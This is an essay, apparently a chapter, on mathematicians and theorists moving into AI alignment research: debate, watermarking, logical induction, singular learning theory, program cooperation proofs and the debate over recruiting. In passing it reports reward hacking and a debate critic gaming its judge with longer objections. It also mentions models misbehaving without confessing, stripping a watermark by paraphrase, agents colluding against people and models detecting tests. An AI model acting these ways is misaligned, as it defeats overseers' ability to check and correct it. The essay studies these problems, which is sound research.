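In experiments before 2026, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, and helped much less when the judge could see everything.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder situation with programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. This explanation is tentative because the study tested only five pairs.

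Elasky and colleagues also found that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the 2018 theorem, the judge's extra power comes from the length of the debate, so experiments like this one have tested the value of a good critic more than they have tested the theory.

A model that trains on a judge's ratings often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested training on debates. The researchers trained a model on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one, and with the critic it held up as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

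This is the best evidence so far that debate can do what its inventors intended. But in early runs the critic cheated by writing longer and longer objections, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer solved this, but also kept it from explaining complicated mistakes. The researchers could not have predicted the cheating from the theorems, which do not describe a judge who is impressed by length.

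People are fallible judges too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific topics and made sure that about half of their volunteers began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser did not help. The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than chance, since each question had only two possible answers.

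Results with AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of similar AI judges discuss their verdicts. Outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, but the reverse was true in more varied groups. The result from similar judges gives some reason to doubt the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

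*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might one day use debate to argue that a system is honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument needs a reliable signal from the judge and further assumptions about how training turns out. The experiments mainly provide evidence about the judge's reliability, which so far has depended heavily on who is judging.

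### Scott Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson was a far more senior recruit. In 2022, when he was about 41 and a leading theorist of quantum computing, he took leave from the University of Texas at Austin and worked at OpenAI for two years. The UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory's *2023 Machine Learning Laboratory Public Lecture with Scott Aaronson* (2023) lists him as holding an endowed professorship.

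Scott Aaronson had known people in alignment since about 2006 but kept his distance because he thought that researchers in any science need either experiments or rigorous mathematics to find out when they are wrong, and alignment seemed to have neither. He explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that language models such as GPT-3 changed his mind because researchers could experiment on them. OpenAI hoped that he would apply the theory of weak verifiers and strong provers. His best-known result there was instead a way to mark text so that its origin can be proved later.

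A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a computer then picks one at random. Aaronson replaced the random choice with one that only looks random. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. To anyone without the key, these numbers look like independent random draws. If a candidate's probability is p, the computer calculates

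r^(1/p)

and chooses the token for which this is largest.

Suppose the next word is "cat" with probability 0.8 or "dog" with probability 0.2, and the key gives r = 0.5 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The scores are 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 and 0.9^5 = 0.59, so the model writes "dog". If r for "dog" had been 0.8, its score would have been 0.8^5 = 0.33, and the model would have written "cat". In general, "dog" wins when its r is greater than the fourth root of the r for "cat". The average of that root over all values from 0 to 1 is 4/5, so "dog" wins one time in five, which matches its probability of 0.2.

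The same is true for any number of tokens. The score of token i is below x if rᵢ is below x^(pᵢ), which happens with probability x^(pᵢ). The score therefore has the density pᵢx^(pᵢ−1). Token i wins with score x if all the other scores are below x, so its total chance of winning is

∫ pᵢ x^(pᵢ−1) × (product of x^(pⱼ) over all other tokens j) dx

with x running from 0 to 1. The exponents add up to the sum of all the probabilities minus 1. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the exponent is zero, and the integral is simply pᵢ. The watermark changes how the computer makes the choice and leaves the odds alone, so it does not make the writing worse. Fu (2024), in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, points out that the rule is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, a known way of drawing random samples.

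Someone with the key can compute r for every token in a document. In ordinary text these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in marked text they tend to be high, because tokens with high values are more likely to be chosen. One test adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over all the tokens. Ordinary text averages 1 per token, while marked text averages 1.5 if the model was always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Over 400 tokens, the marked text would average 600 and ordinary text 400, with chance variation in ordinary text of only about 20.

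The signal is weaker in real text because there is often only one likely next token. A list of the first hundred primes, for example, cannot carry a watermark. Still, the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens were usually enough to detect the watermark. It survives small edits, but Aaronson said from the beginning that having another AI paraphrase the text would remove it.

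OpenAI never used the watermark for ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. Aaronson told Axios, in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), that the company was also wary of offering a public detector, since people trying to remove the watermark could use it too. He still thought the tool worthwhile, because most students who cheat put little effort into it.

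Other companies adopted the idea. Google DeepMind put a very similar method into its Gemini models. In August 2026, new European rules began requiring machine-readable marks on AI output, and Anthropic started watermarking Claude's text worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* traces Anthropic's method through Google's back to Aaronson's. OpenAI supports the European code of practice, but the measures it lists in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) are for images.

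Aaronson's watermark for AI output is probably the most widely used work by a senior theorist since moving into AI safety. It fits the pattern of newcomers doing best with tools they have already mastered, since it relies on pseudorandom numbers, which complexity theorists use routinely. Some of his colleagues in alignment object that they want to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, and have little interest in catching students who cheat with AI. He replies that the question of whether an AI's output can always carry a mark of its origin matters for dangerous systems too. That is reasonable, but a system trying to hide its work could paraphrase it to remove the mark.

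### Open problems, and a theorist who turned to experiments

In late 2025 Aaronson wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment* that, after several years of work on the subject, he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of problems where their perspective seemed to help. He thought that nearly all the field's recent progress had come from trying things and seeing what worked.

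One of his problems comes from Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a small group in Berkeley. It concerns a neural network whose connections look random but which never produces a certain kind of output, whatever the input. This would be very unlikely in a truly random network. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network behaves this way, there is a reason short enough for someone to check. If he is right, it may be possible to prove, without testing every input, that a network will never do something terrible. Aaronson suspects that the reason will often be too complicated to check.

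Aaronson and a student, John Dunbar, have worked out which random networks the question makes sense for. Some networks give nearly the same output for every input, so there is no coincidence to explain. In very wide networks, the outputs for different inputs are unrelated only if the function that each unit applies averages to zero over a bell curve. The function most commonly used turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its average is about 0.4, so it doesn't meet this condition unless that average is subtracted. The work is careful and adds real rigor, but it is only a preliminary step toward an answer.

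Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful exchange.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor known for work in cryptography and complexity theory, joined OpenAI in his late forties and has mostly done experiments there. He co-wrote a 2024 paper on "deliberative alignment", in which a model learns the text of its safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. He also worked on a 2025 study of "confessions", in which a model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it broke any instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in about 4% of cases.

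This work contains no important theorems, but the second idea resembles incentive design, which theorists know well. Like Abbott in neuroscience, Barak seems to have adopted the new field's methods instead of asking it to adopt his. This is consistent with his view of his old field in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, where he doubts that solving open problems is the most important thing mathematicians do. But large teams wrote these papers, and OpenAI's engineers might have done much the same without him.

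### Alignment as pure mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, made the most determined attempt to turn alignment into mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, co-founded it under another name in 2000. From about 2013, MIRI held workshops for mathematicians and published open problems about idealized agents, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and when it can trust a successor smarter than it is. Most of the mathematicians who joined were young, often just out of graduate school.

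Their best-known result is logical induction, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. It therefore gives the statement "the billionth digit of π is a 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, even if nobody has done the calculation. A sensible person would say 10%, and Garrabrant and his colleagues wanted a theory that would also give 10%.

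"Logical Induction" describes a market in contracts on mathematical statements. Each contract costs between 0 and 1 dollar and pays a dollar if its statement turns out to be true. Suppose the market prices "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader who sells these contracts will pay out on only about one in ten and make an average of 40 cents on each. A logical inductor is a set of prices that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit in this way forever. Its prices for these statements must therefore settle at about 10 cents, long before anyone has computed the digits.

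Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can find such prices. Each day it considers a few more traders and sets prices at which their combined trades cannot make money. A reasoner that uses these prices as its beliefs has many other good properties, including justified trust in its own later beliefs. But the method is far too slow to run, and nobody knows how to find anything like it inside a neural network.

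In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review MIRI's research, and made MIRI a fairly small grant while stating strong reservations about the work. A year later it gave $3.75 million, partly because another expert had thought very highly of logical induction. In 2020 MIRI reported that a newer line of research had largely failed, and at the start of 2024 it said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now concentrates on persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence.

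Like Rashevsky's program, MIRI's began with idealized systems, judged results mainly by their internal consistency, and had little contact with the people who built or studied real ones. MIRI had a better excuse, since nobody could experiment on an advanced AI in 2013. Logical induction is also more like the McCulloch–Pitts neuron than like Rashevsky's drop, because it answers an interesting question even if no AI ever reasons that way. But while MIRI was studying ideal agents, engineers were building neural networks that fitted its definitions badly, and most alignment researchers came to see the problems it had chosen as less urgent. Some people who worked on the program would say that MIRI chose the right problems and the rest of the field gave up on them too soon.

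### Geometry and physics inside neural networks

Daniel Murfet has stayed closer to real neural networks. He was an algebraic geometer with a permanent position at the University of Melbourne, and according to the announcement by Resolution, a research organization he helped found, he "left tenure" to apply singular learning theory to alignment. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed that theory by 2009 for statistical models in which many different parameter settings do the same thing, and neural networks are an extreme example of such models.

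The central quantity in the theory, the learning coefficient λ, measures how fast the region of low error around a solution shrinks as the allowed error ε gets smaller. In a model with one parameter w and error w², the error stays below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so the region's width shrinks as ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the width shrinks only as ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A lower λ means a broader region and, in effect, a simpler solution.

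Watanabe showed that a learner who follows the rules of probability will prefer the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average error. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 100. The learner prefers the simple one until there are about 104,000 examples, and then switches to the complicated one. A model might therefore change its way of solving a problem rather suddenly as it sees more data, which is something people responsible for its safety would like to predict.

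Murfet and researchers at Timaeus, a nonprofit built around the theory, estimated λ during the training of a language model with about three million parameters. Changes in λ divided the training into stages, in which the model learned first which words often follow one another, then longer phrases, and then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In 2025 Timaeus researchers used related methods to estimate which training examples had influenced a model's behavior, and applied them to models with billions of parameters. These measurements are useful, but so far researchers have mostly used them to rediscover things they could also find in other ways.

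Joar Skalse, another alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize well. It shows that a learner favors solutions with a low λ, but not that those solutions are the right ones for the problems people care about. The theory also describes an ideal learner, while real training follows the slope of the error downhill and may never reach the solution such a learner would favor.

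Physicists have entered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, turned to machine learning around the age of fifty. In 2023 he and Wes Gurnee found that they could use simple formulas to calculate a city's latitude and longitude from the activity inside Meta's language model Llama 2. This did not prove that the model used the information. In 2024 Tegmark's group found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday. When the researchers changed a model's position on the circle, its answer changed as expected.

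In the same year Paul Riechers, a physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, made a bolder prediction. They trained a small network on sequences from a process with hidden states and calculated what beliefs about those states an ideal predictor would hold. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted on a triangle, and the two researchers then found the same fractal inside the network. Few results in alignment began with a prediction this specific, and it is a good example of a physicist's taste in research. The data were artificial, though, and nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for ordinary English.

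Critics in the field worry more about whether such findings are enough than about whether they are true. Researchers who know how a model represents weekdays are still far from having a test for deception. Physicists' most influential discovery about language models may even have made alignment harder. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then a professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a model's errors fall predictably as it gets more data and computing power. Companies used these scaling laws mainly to plan larger models.

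Theorists who work on debate and theorists who work on singular learning theory are now working together. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus were starting an organization called Sequent because, in their view, "alignment is not on track". The organization, now called Resolution, has Irving and Murfet among its founders and has announced a $160 million grant. Funders evidently think this kind of work is promising, but the grant is not evidence that it has succeeded.

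### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made a much smaller change, from building neural networks to warning about them. Few people have been more senior when they changed direction. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on deep learning.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, and he has not started a research program on alignment. He has instead drawn attention to the dangers. Journalists and politicians who had ignored similar warnings from less famous people listened to him, much as young physicists listened to Schrödinger, although Hinton knew neural networks far better than Schrödinger knew genetics. Other leading researchers, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, think the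 warnings are greatly exaggerated.

Bengio was 59 when he changed the direction of his work, also in 2023. He led the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal, with about $30 million. LawZero aims to build what he calls a Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without goals of its own. It could, for example, block another AI's actions if they seem too likely to cause harm.

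Such a guard should consider several theories of the world, not just the most likely one. Suppose it gives a probability of 95% to a theory on which some action has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and 5% to a theory on which the chance is 50%. The average risk is 2.6%, nearly all of it from the less likely theory. Bengio and colleagues have studied even more cautious rules, which give extra weight to the most alarming theory that is still plausible given the evidence. They proved limits on the danger such rules would let through, assuming that the true theory is among those considered and that the guard can calculate the probabilities correctly, which no one can yet do for anything as complicated as the real world.

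Bengio has changed what research gets done as well as how much attention alignment receives, since few other laboratories of this size are built around systems without goals. The new work also reflects his earlier interests, because he had spent the previous few years on methods for training networks to sample many possible explanations of the same data. Critics reply that a system that can predict the results of any action is easy to turn into an agent, by asking it which action would work best. They also doubt that companies will choose a system that only gives cautious advice while their competitors sell agents that do the work.

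## The 2026 drive to recruit mathematicians, and the arguments about it

On July 23, 2026, four mathematicians received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, at a congress in Philadelphia. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports what they said when asked about their plans afterwards. One meant to keep working on partial differential equations, another had no idea, and Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old professor at the University of Toronto, said he was about to join OpenAI's safety team.

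### Tsimerman's reasons and his colleagues' doubts

Tsimerman was a senior researcher when he moved. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes how he took up the André–Oort conjecture as a graduate student and posted a full proof with two colleagues in 2021. Roughly, the conjecture is that if many points with unusual numerical properties appear together in one region of a geometric space, there must be a geometric reason.

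Jacob Tsimerman has two main reasons for changing direction. He fears what AI could do. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he co-wrote a paper in 2025 on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. He also expects mathematics to change radically. He told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because the career they would be training for may not exist.

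He has been frank about how exposed his own work is. In a post summarized by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), he said that he spends nearly all his time solving problems, and that his main area of research would disappear if anyone proved the general form of a single conjecture, Zilber–Pink.

Ultracold's *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI With Me*, by a journalist who interviewed Tsimerman for almost an hour, reports that he has not yet found the joy in AI research that he finds in mathematics, but feels compelled to do it because the risks are so great. Delbrück and Abbott, by contrast, were captivated by what they saw in a biologist's laboratory. Duty may also carry someone through a year as a beginner, but their histories are not evidence that it will. Tsimerman is on leave from Toronto, and the podcast TOE describes his departure from academia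 as temporary, so he may not stay in the field.

At OpenAI he hopes to use the formal language of mathematics and its methods of verification to study AI. He is especially interested in systems of many AI agents, and in proofs that such systems will not behave in unintended ways. Tsimerman (2026) argues in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and rigorously.

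In September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute will bypass academic peer review to publish ideas as fast as possible. This need not be reckless, even in a field with so few independent checks, but the institute will need people who read its papers closely. That is how complexity theorists found the error in the theorem on prover-estimator debate.

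Many colleagues disliked Tsimerman's move to OpenAI. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports harsh criticism, and a professor who spoke anonymously to Coda Story called it "a dick move". Luca Ambrogioni, who works on machine learning, raised a more useful doubt, comparing the move to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. Tsimerman excels at proving very hard theorems, and OpenAI may have little use for that skill.

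In mathematics, Tsimerman has looked for areas where he could bring expertise that was "useful but not yet used", which he calls the golden goose. This habit has served other newcomers well. He used tools from the André–Oort problem to prove a 1970s conjecture in another part of geometry. But that was still mathematics, and everyone in the new area agreed on what counted as a proof.

### Two invitations to mathematicians

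Other mathematicians have tried to recruit colleagues in writing. Xiaoyu He, who posts online as alkjash, wrote an exposition of the existential risk from AI for mathematicians, then a follow-up answering their common questions, such as whether one subject can really use so many people and whether it is all ugly linear algebra. Xiaoyu He replies that AI safety is a large collection of problems, from keeping control of a powerful system to checking that nobody is secretly training a new one during a pause. Xiaoyu He also compares the present to the Second World War, when mathematicians worked on codes, ballistics and the atomic bomb. LessWrong, a forum where a lot of alignment research first appears, automatically rejected the post because AI had helped write it.

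The wartime comparison leaves out the difficulty that a mathematician who enters alignment often has to find the question first. Wartime mathematicians usually worked for people who already had a definite one. Abraham Wald, for example, had records of damaged aircraft and knew what the military wanted to learn from them.

Levine's invitation, published in September 2026, is meant to help with this by posing the questions. It has a section for each of several branches of mathematics, so readers can turn to their own. Logicians and game theorists will find problems about cooperation between AI systems, and probabilists will find problems about what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs. Algebraists can study how a network represents concepts, and analysts and geometers can study which of the many possible solutions training will find. Each section ends with at least one open problem.

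This arrangement fits the finding that newcomers do best with tools they have already mastered. The drawback is that a geometer who turns to the geometry section will find the most interesting geometric problem in alignment, which may not be one of the hundred most important alignment problems.

### How long a proof do two programs need?

One of Levine's problems turns a vague worry into a question that a mathematician could start on immediately. The worry is that AI agents will soon make deals with one another on people's behalf, and that they might fail to cooperate when everyone would gain, or cooperate against the people they work for.

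Game theorists use a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma to study the failure to cooperate. Suppose two programs each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A program scores more by defecting whatever its opponent does, so if both choose on that basis, each gets 1 point instead of 3.

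The game changes if the programs can read each other's code before they choose. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then it would defect against a program that differed by one blank space. A program called FairBot has a better rule. It cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements about programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

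When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. Yet six researchers, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, proved that the two cooperate. They used a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
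2. Suppose P has a proof. Each FairBot searches through all possible proofs, so each will find this one, learn that its opponent cooperates, and cooperate too. P is then true.
3. The proof system can carry out the reasoning in step 2 for itself, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

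No real program can search forever, so Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, studied a version of FairBot that gives up after checking every proof up to a fixed length. Two copies still cooperate if that length is large enough, and Levine asks how large it must be. More precisely, if a proof system has a k-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P is true", how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need?

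Levine would like an upper limit on the proof's length that grows as a polynomial, such as k². For k = 1,000, that would be a million symbols, which a computer can read almost instantly. If the length grew as 2ᵏ instead, the proof would have about 10³⁰¹ symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. As a first step, Levine suggests programming two simple agents and recording the smallest k at which they begin to cooperate.

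This is an excellent question by a mathematician's standards because it has a definite answer, nobody needs to know anything about AI to work on it, and experts would recognize a correct solution. But it leaves out several parts of the original worry.

The largest loss is the AI itself, because FairBot's code specifies exactly what it will do, while a language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Nobody can prove a statement like "this model will cooperate" about a language model. Levine acknowledges that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to estimate how likely that program is to cooperate, and points to logical induction as one theory of how to do this.

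A short proof may also be impossible to find. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, strings of 100 symbols, so a program that tries them one by one will never reach a proof of any interesting length. Programs might get around this by giving each other proofs to check, or they could simulate each other instead. To keep the simulations from going on forever, each program could skip the simulation and just act a small fraction of the time, say 5%. The chain would then end after about 20 steps on average.

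Finally, the question no longer separates good cooperation from bad. Levine warns that agents that can read each other's code might collude against people in ways people cannot detect. A shorter proof would make such collusion easier too, so someone who solved the problem would still not know whether the result was good or bad.

### Yudkowsky's case against recruiting the eminent

Many people in alignment doubted the whole idea of recruiting famous theorists long before 2026. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it would not work to pay acknowledged geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment research. His case rests on four premises:

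- Eminent theorists made their names in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad ones.
- Alignment is not such a field. Researchers can test their methods on weak systems, but if a method fails on a system powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the failure.
- People who do great work with clear feedback may not be able to do it without.
- Newcomers do not know where the real difficulties are and cannot recognize good work. Most of the people who would fund them can't either.

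Yudkowsky conceded that very able people have a better chance than most, especially if they are in their twenties, are really interested, and have done the reading. But he was somewhat more hopeful about promising large payments to anyone who produced good work.

The premise about feedback in theorists' old fields is only partly true of mathematics, where feedback is reliable but often slow. Tsimerman's doctoral adviser, Peter Sarnak, used to give him very hard problems. When Tsimerman came back after a few months having got nowhere, Sarnak would say "Great" and hand him another. The André–Oort conjecture took more than a decade. A leading mathematician is therefore used to long stretches without success, but Tsimerman could always tell a proof from a failed attempt. Xiaoyu He describes doing some of his best mathematics alone "in an empty room", judging his own progress. He could do that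 because a mathematician can check an argument without anyone's help. Nobody can find out whether a language model is honest that way, so his example supports Yudkowsky more than it answers him.

The premise about alignment was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because researchers can now test some methods by experiment, as they have with debate. Paul Christiano also argued, in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. But Yudkowsky's worry is about systems far more capable than today's. If the serious failures show up first in weaker systems, where researchers can recognize them, then alignment has feedback and it is improving, but if capable systems behave well until nobody can stop them, the feedback is misleading. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because some models can already detect when they are being tested.

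The history of biology gives Yudkowsky some support on whether talent carries over between fields. Delbrück could get quick answers from experiments on phages, and Rashevsky had nothing comparable. But this also suggests putting eminent recruits where there are experiments. The history counts mainly against paying them to think about superintelligence in the abstract.

The premise that newcomers can't recognize good work is too strong. The theorists who corrected the debate theorem were newcomers, and they could spot the mistake because it was mathematical. But a complexity theorist has no special advantage in judging whether the theorem's assumptions will hold for a real AI.

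The premise is also hard to test. Yudkowsky wrote that funders would need him to evaluate everything, but if almost nobody else can tell good alignment research from bad, nobody can check whether he is right. Christiano objected that society had spent very little effort on alignment, so the failures of Yudkowsky's institute were weak evidence about what others could do. Funders who paid for results afterwards would still need someone to decide which results deserve the money.

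Yudkowsky's premises are a good reason not to expect much from a researcher's reputation alone. They are a weaker reason not to recruit, because he thought able people who had done the reading were more promising than average, and recruits can do the reading.

### Do mathematicians have the best taste?

Xiaoyu He claims almost the opposite of Yudkowsky. He argues that language models can now handle much of the technical work in AI research, so people's remaining contribution is research taste, and says, "There's nobody with better taste than mathematicians."

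As evidence, Xiaoyu He mentions that many leading researchers in AI and alignment have backgrounds in mathematics or theoretical computer science. This evidence suffers from survivorship bias, because nobody has counted the people with the same background who tried alignment and achieved nothing.

Mathematicians are surely good at choosing problems in mathematics, but the same sense of elegance has often misled theorists in other fields. Dorothy Wrinch's protein cages and the comma-free code were both beautiful, and both turned out to be wrong. Elegance was a poor guide to living things partly because they are the product of a long and untidy history. A neural network also comes out of a long process that rewards whatever works. Physicists have found circles and fractals inside such networks, so elegance is of some use there, but nobody should assume that the important parts will be elegant.

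Xiaoyu He assures mathematicians that parts of alignment are as beautiful as anything in pure mathematics, citing the theory of idealized agents as a leading example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on that theory for years, with little effect on real systems. Mathematicians who choose problems for their beauty may therefore be drawn to the part of the field least connected to actual AI systems.

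Tsimerman has a different kind of taste. He told Quanta Magazine that he loves solving hard problems first, and that "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win." In the last years before he won the medal, he gave up side projects he enjoyed and chose projects he thought would matter most to the mathematicians judging his work. He judged correctly, which takes skill, but that skill depended on knowing what a settled community of experts values, and alignment has no such community.

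Someone could test the claim about taste by asking mathematicians, machine learning engineers and experienced alignment researchers to rank the same few hundred research proposals, then comparing the rankings with what the projects had produced five years later. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to make the more modest claim that mathematicians are unusually good at noticing badly posed questions, and that alignment has many of them.

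### Recruits who speed up AI

A mathematician who joins an AI company might also do harm. Jared Kaplan's scaling laws, for example, helped companies build larger models. Xiaoyu He points out that mathematicians are partly responsible for how good AI has become at mathematics, because they have written many of the tests that developers use to guide progress, such as the problem collection FrontierMath. According to 量子位, one of Tsimerman's former students now works at Anthropic and used its model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

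Safety research can have the same effect. Suppose a theorist finds a way to stop models from exploiting mistakes in how their work is graded. The models will be more honest but also more useful, so their developer will have more reason to train them further and sell them more widely.

AI companies may value a recruited mathematician's reputation more than the research. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story that AI companies present mathematics as the hardest intellectual activity, so that success in it suggests they can solve everything else. A Fields medalist on the staff helps them make that case. Max Weinreich, a mathematician at the City University of New York, instead wants mathematicians to use their authority to oppose AI's development, and to refuse to use AI themselves.

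Tsimerman has said that the best place for him to work on safety is inside a company that builds AI. This is reasonable, because a lab has the newest models and the engineers who made them, and Rashevsky's career shows what can happen to a theorist without that kind of contact. But it does not address the worry that Tsimerman's work or reputation will help OpenAI move faster.

He seems to rely on governments for that. BetaKit reports that he welcomed an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked the United States to build the means to slow or pause AI development. He also told Ultracold's author that every new model should undergo strict testing under an international agreement, somewhat like the treaties on nuclear weapons. Such rules would bind his employer along with everyone else, but he has taken the job before they are in place.

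His example may influence other people more than his theorems do. The day after the announcement, he told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity to "direct people into AI safety as much as I can" (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). In August he helped organize a meeting of about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI's offices. One future they discussed was for mathematics to turn to AI safety, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*.

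Some of the people who follow him to the labs will not work on safety. One mathematician complained in 2026 that colleagues who had run leading research groups for decades were going to OpenAI without having thought about existential risk for five minutes. The same mathematician suggested that talking some of them out of going would be much easier than getting them to do useful alignment research. If that is right, a recruiter who persuades ten mathematicians to avoid work that makes AI more capable may do more good than one who recruits one theorist to alignment.

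### When proofs become cheap

Theorists are also becoming easier to recruit because AI threatens their old work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July, and OpenAI released ten more major results around the beginning of August.

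In September the company published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Gamburd reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that about ten thousand AI agents produced it in 88 hours. The proof was 166 pages long, with 616,000 lines of computer-checked code, and nobody was known to have read all of it when it was published.

Many mathematicians think people will still be needed to decide what to prove and to build the theories that make sense of it. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, expects mathematicians to supply new ideas and frameworks while AI fills in the technical details. One of OpenAI's ten results provides some evidence for this view. It was an infinite structure called a non-sofic group, and it filled a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. Kun and Thom soon published a simpler version that built on it. Thom told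 The Washington Post that the new concepts had come from people working through the proof, "so it’s not yet the AI that does it."

Sarnak has proposed a harder test. As Gamburd describes it, an AI must determine, without outside data or theory, whether a conjecture made about a century ago by the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. Mathematicians proved the conjecture only after developing large new theories. Sarnak predicts that the AI would fail because it could not invent such theories.

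Tsimerman is skeptical of limits like these. He recalls people saying that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it might win competitions but would never do research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which measures AI's abilities, thinks the evidence so far could mean either that AI will run out of really new ideas or that it will go on to build theories.

Posing questions may not remain a job only humans can do, either. While Levine was writing the invitation to mathematicians, Claude and GPT generated more than a hundred pages of open problems in AI safety, which Levine has since published for others to work on. It is too early to know how many of the problems are good.

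AI that proves theorems quickly could make a good theorist more valuable to alignment, at least for a while. Suppose a theorist needs a month to turn a worry into a precise question and a year to answer it. They can then try about one formulation a year, and may not find out until the end that it didn't capture the worry. If AI can answer each question in a day, the same theorist can try nearly twelve a year, and most of the work will be judging which one captures the worry.

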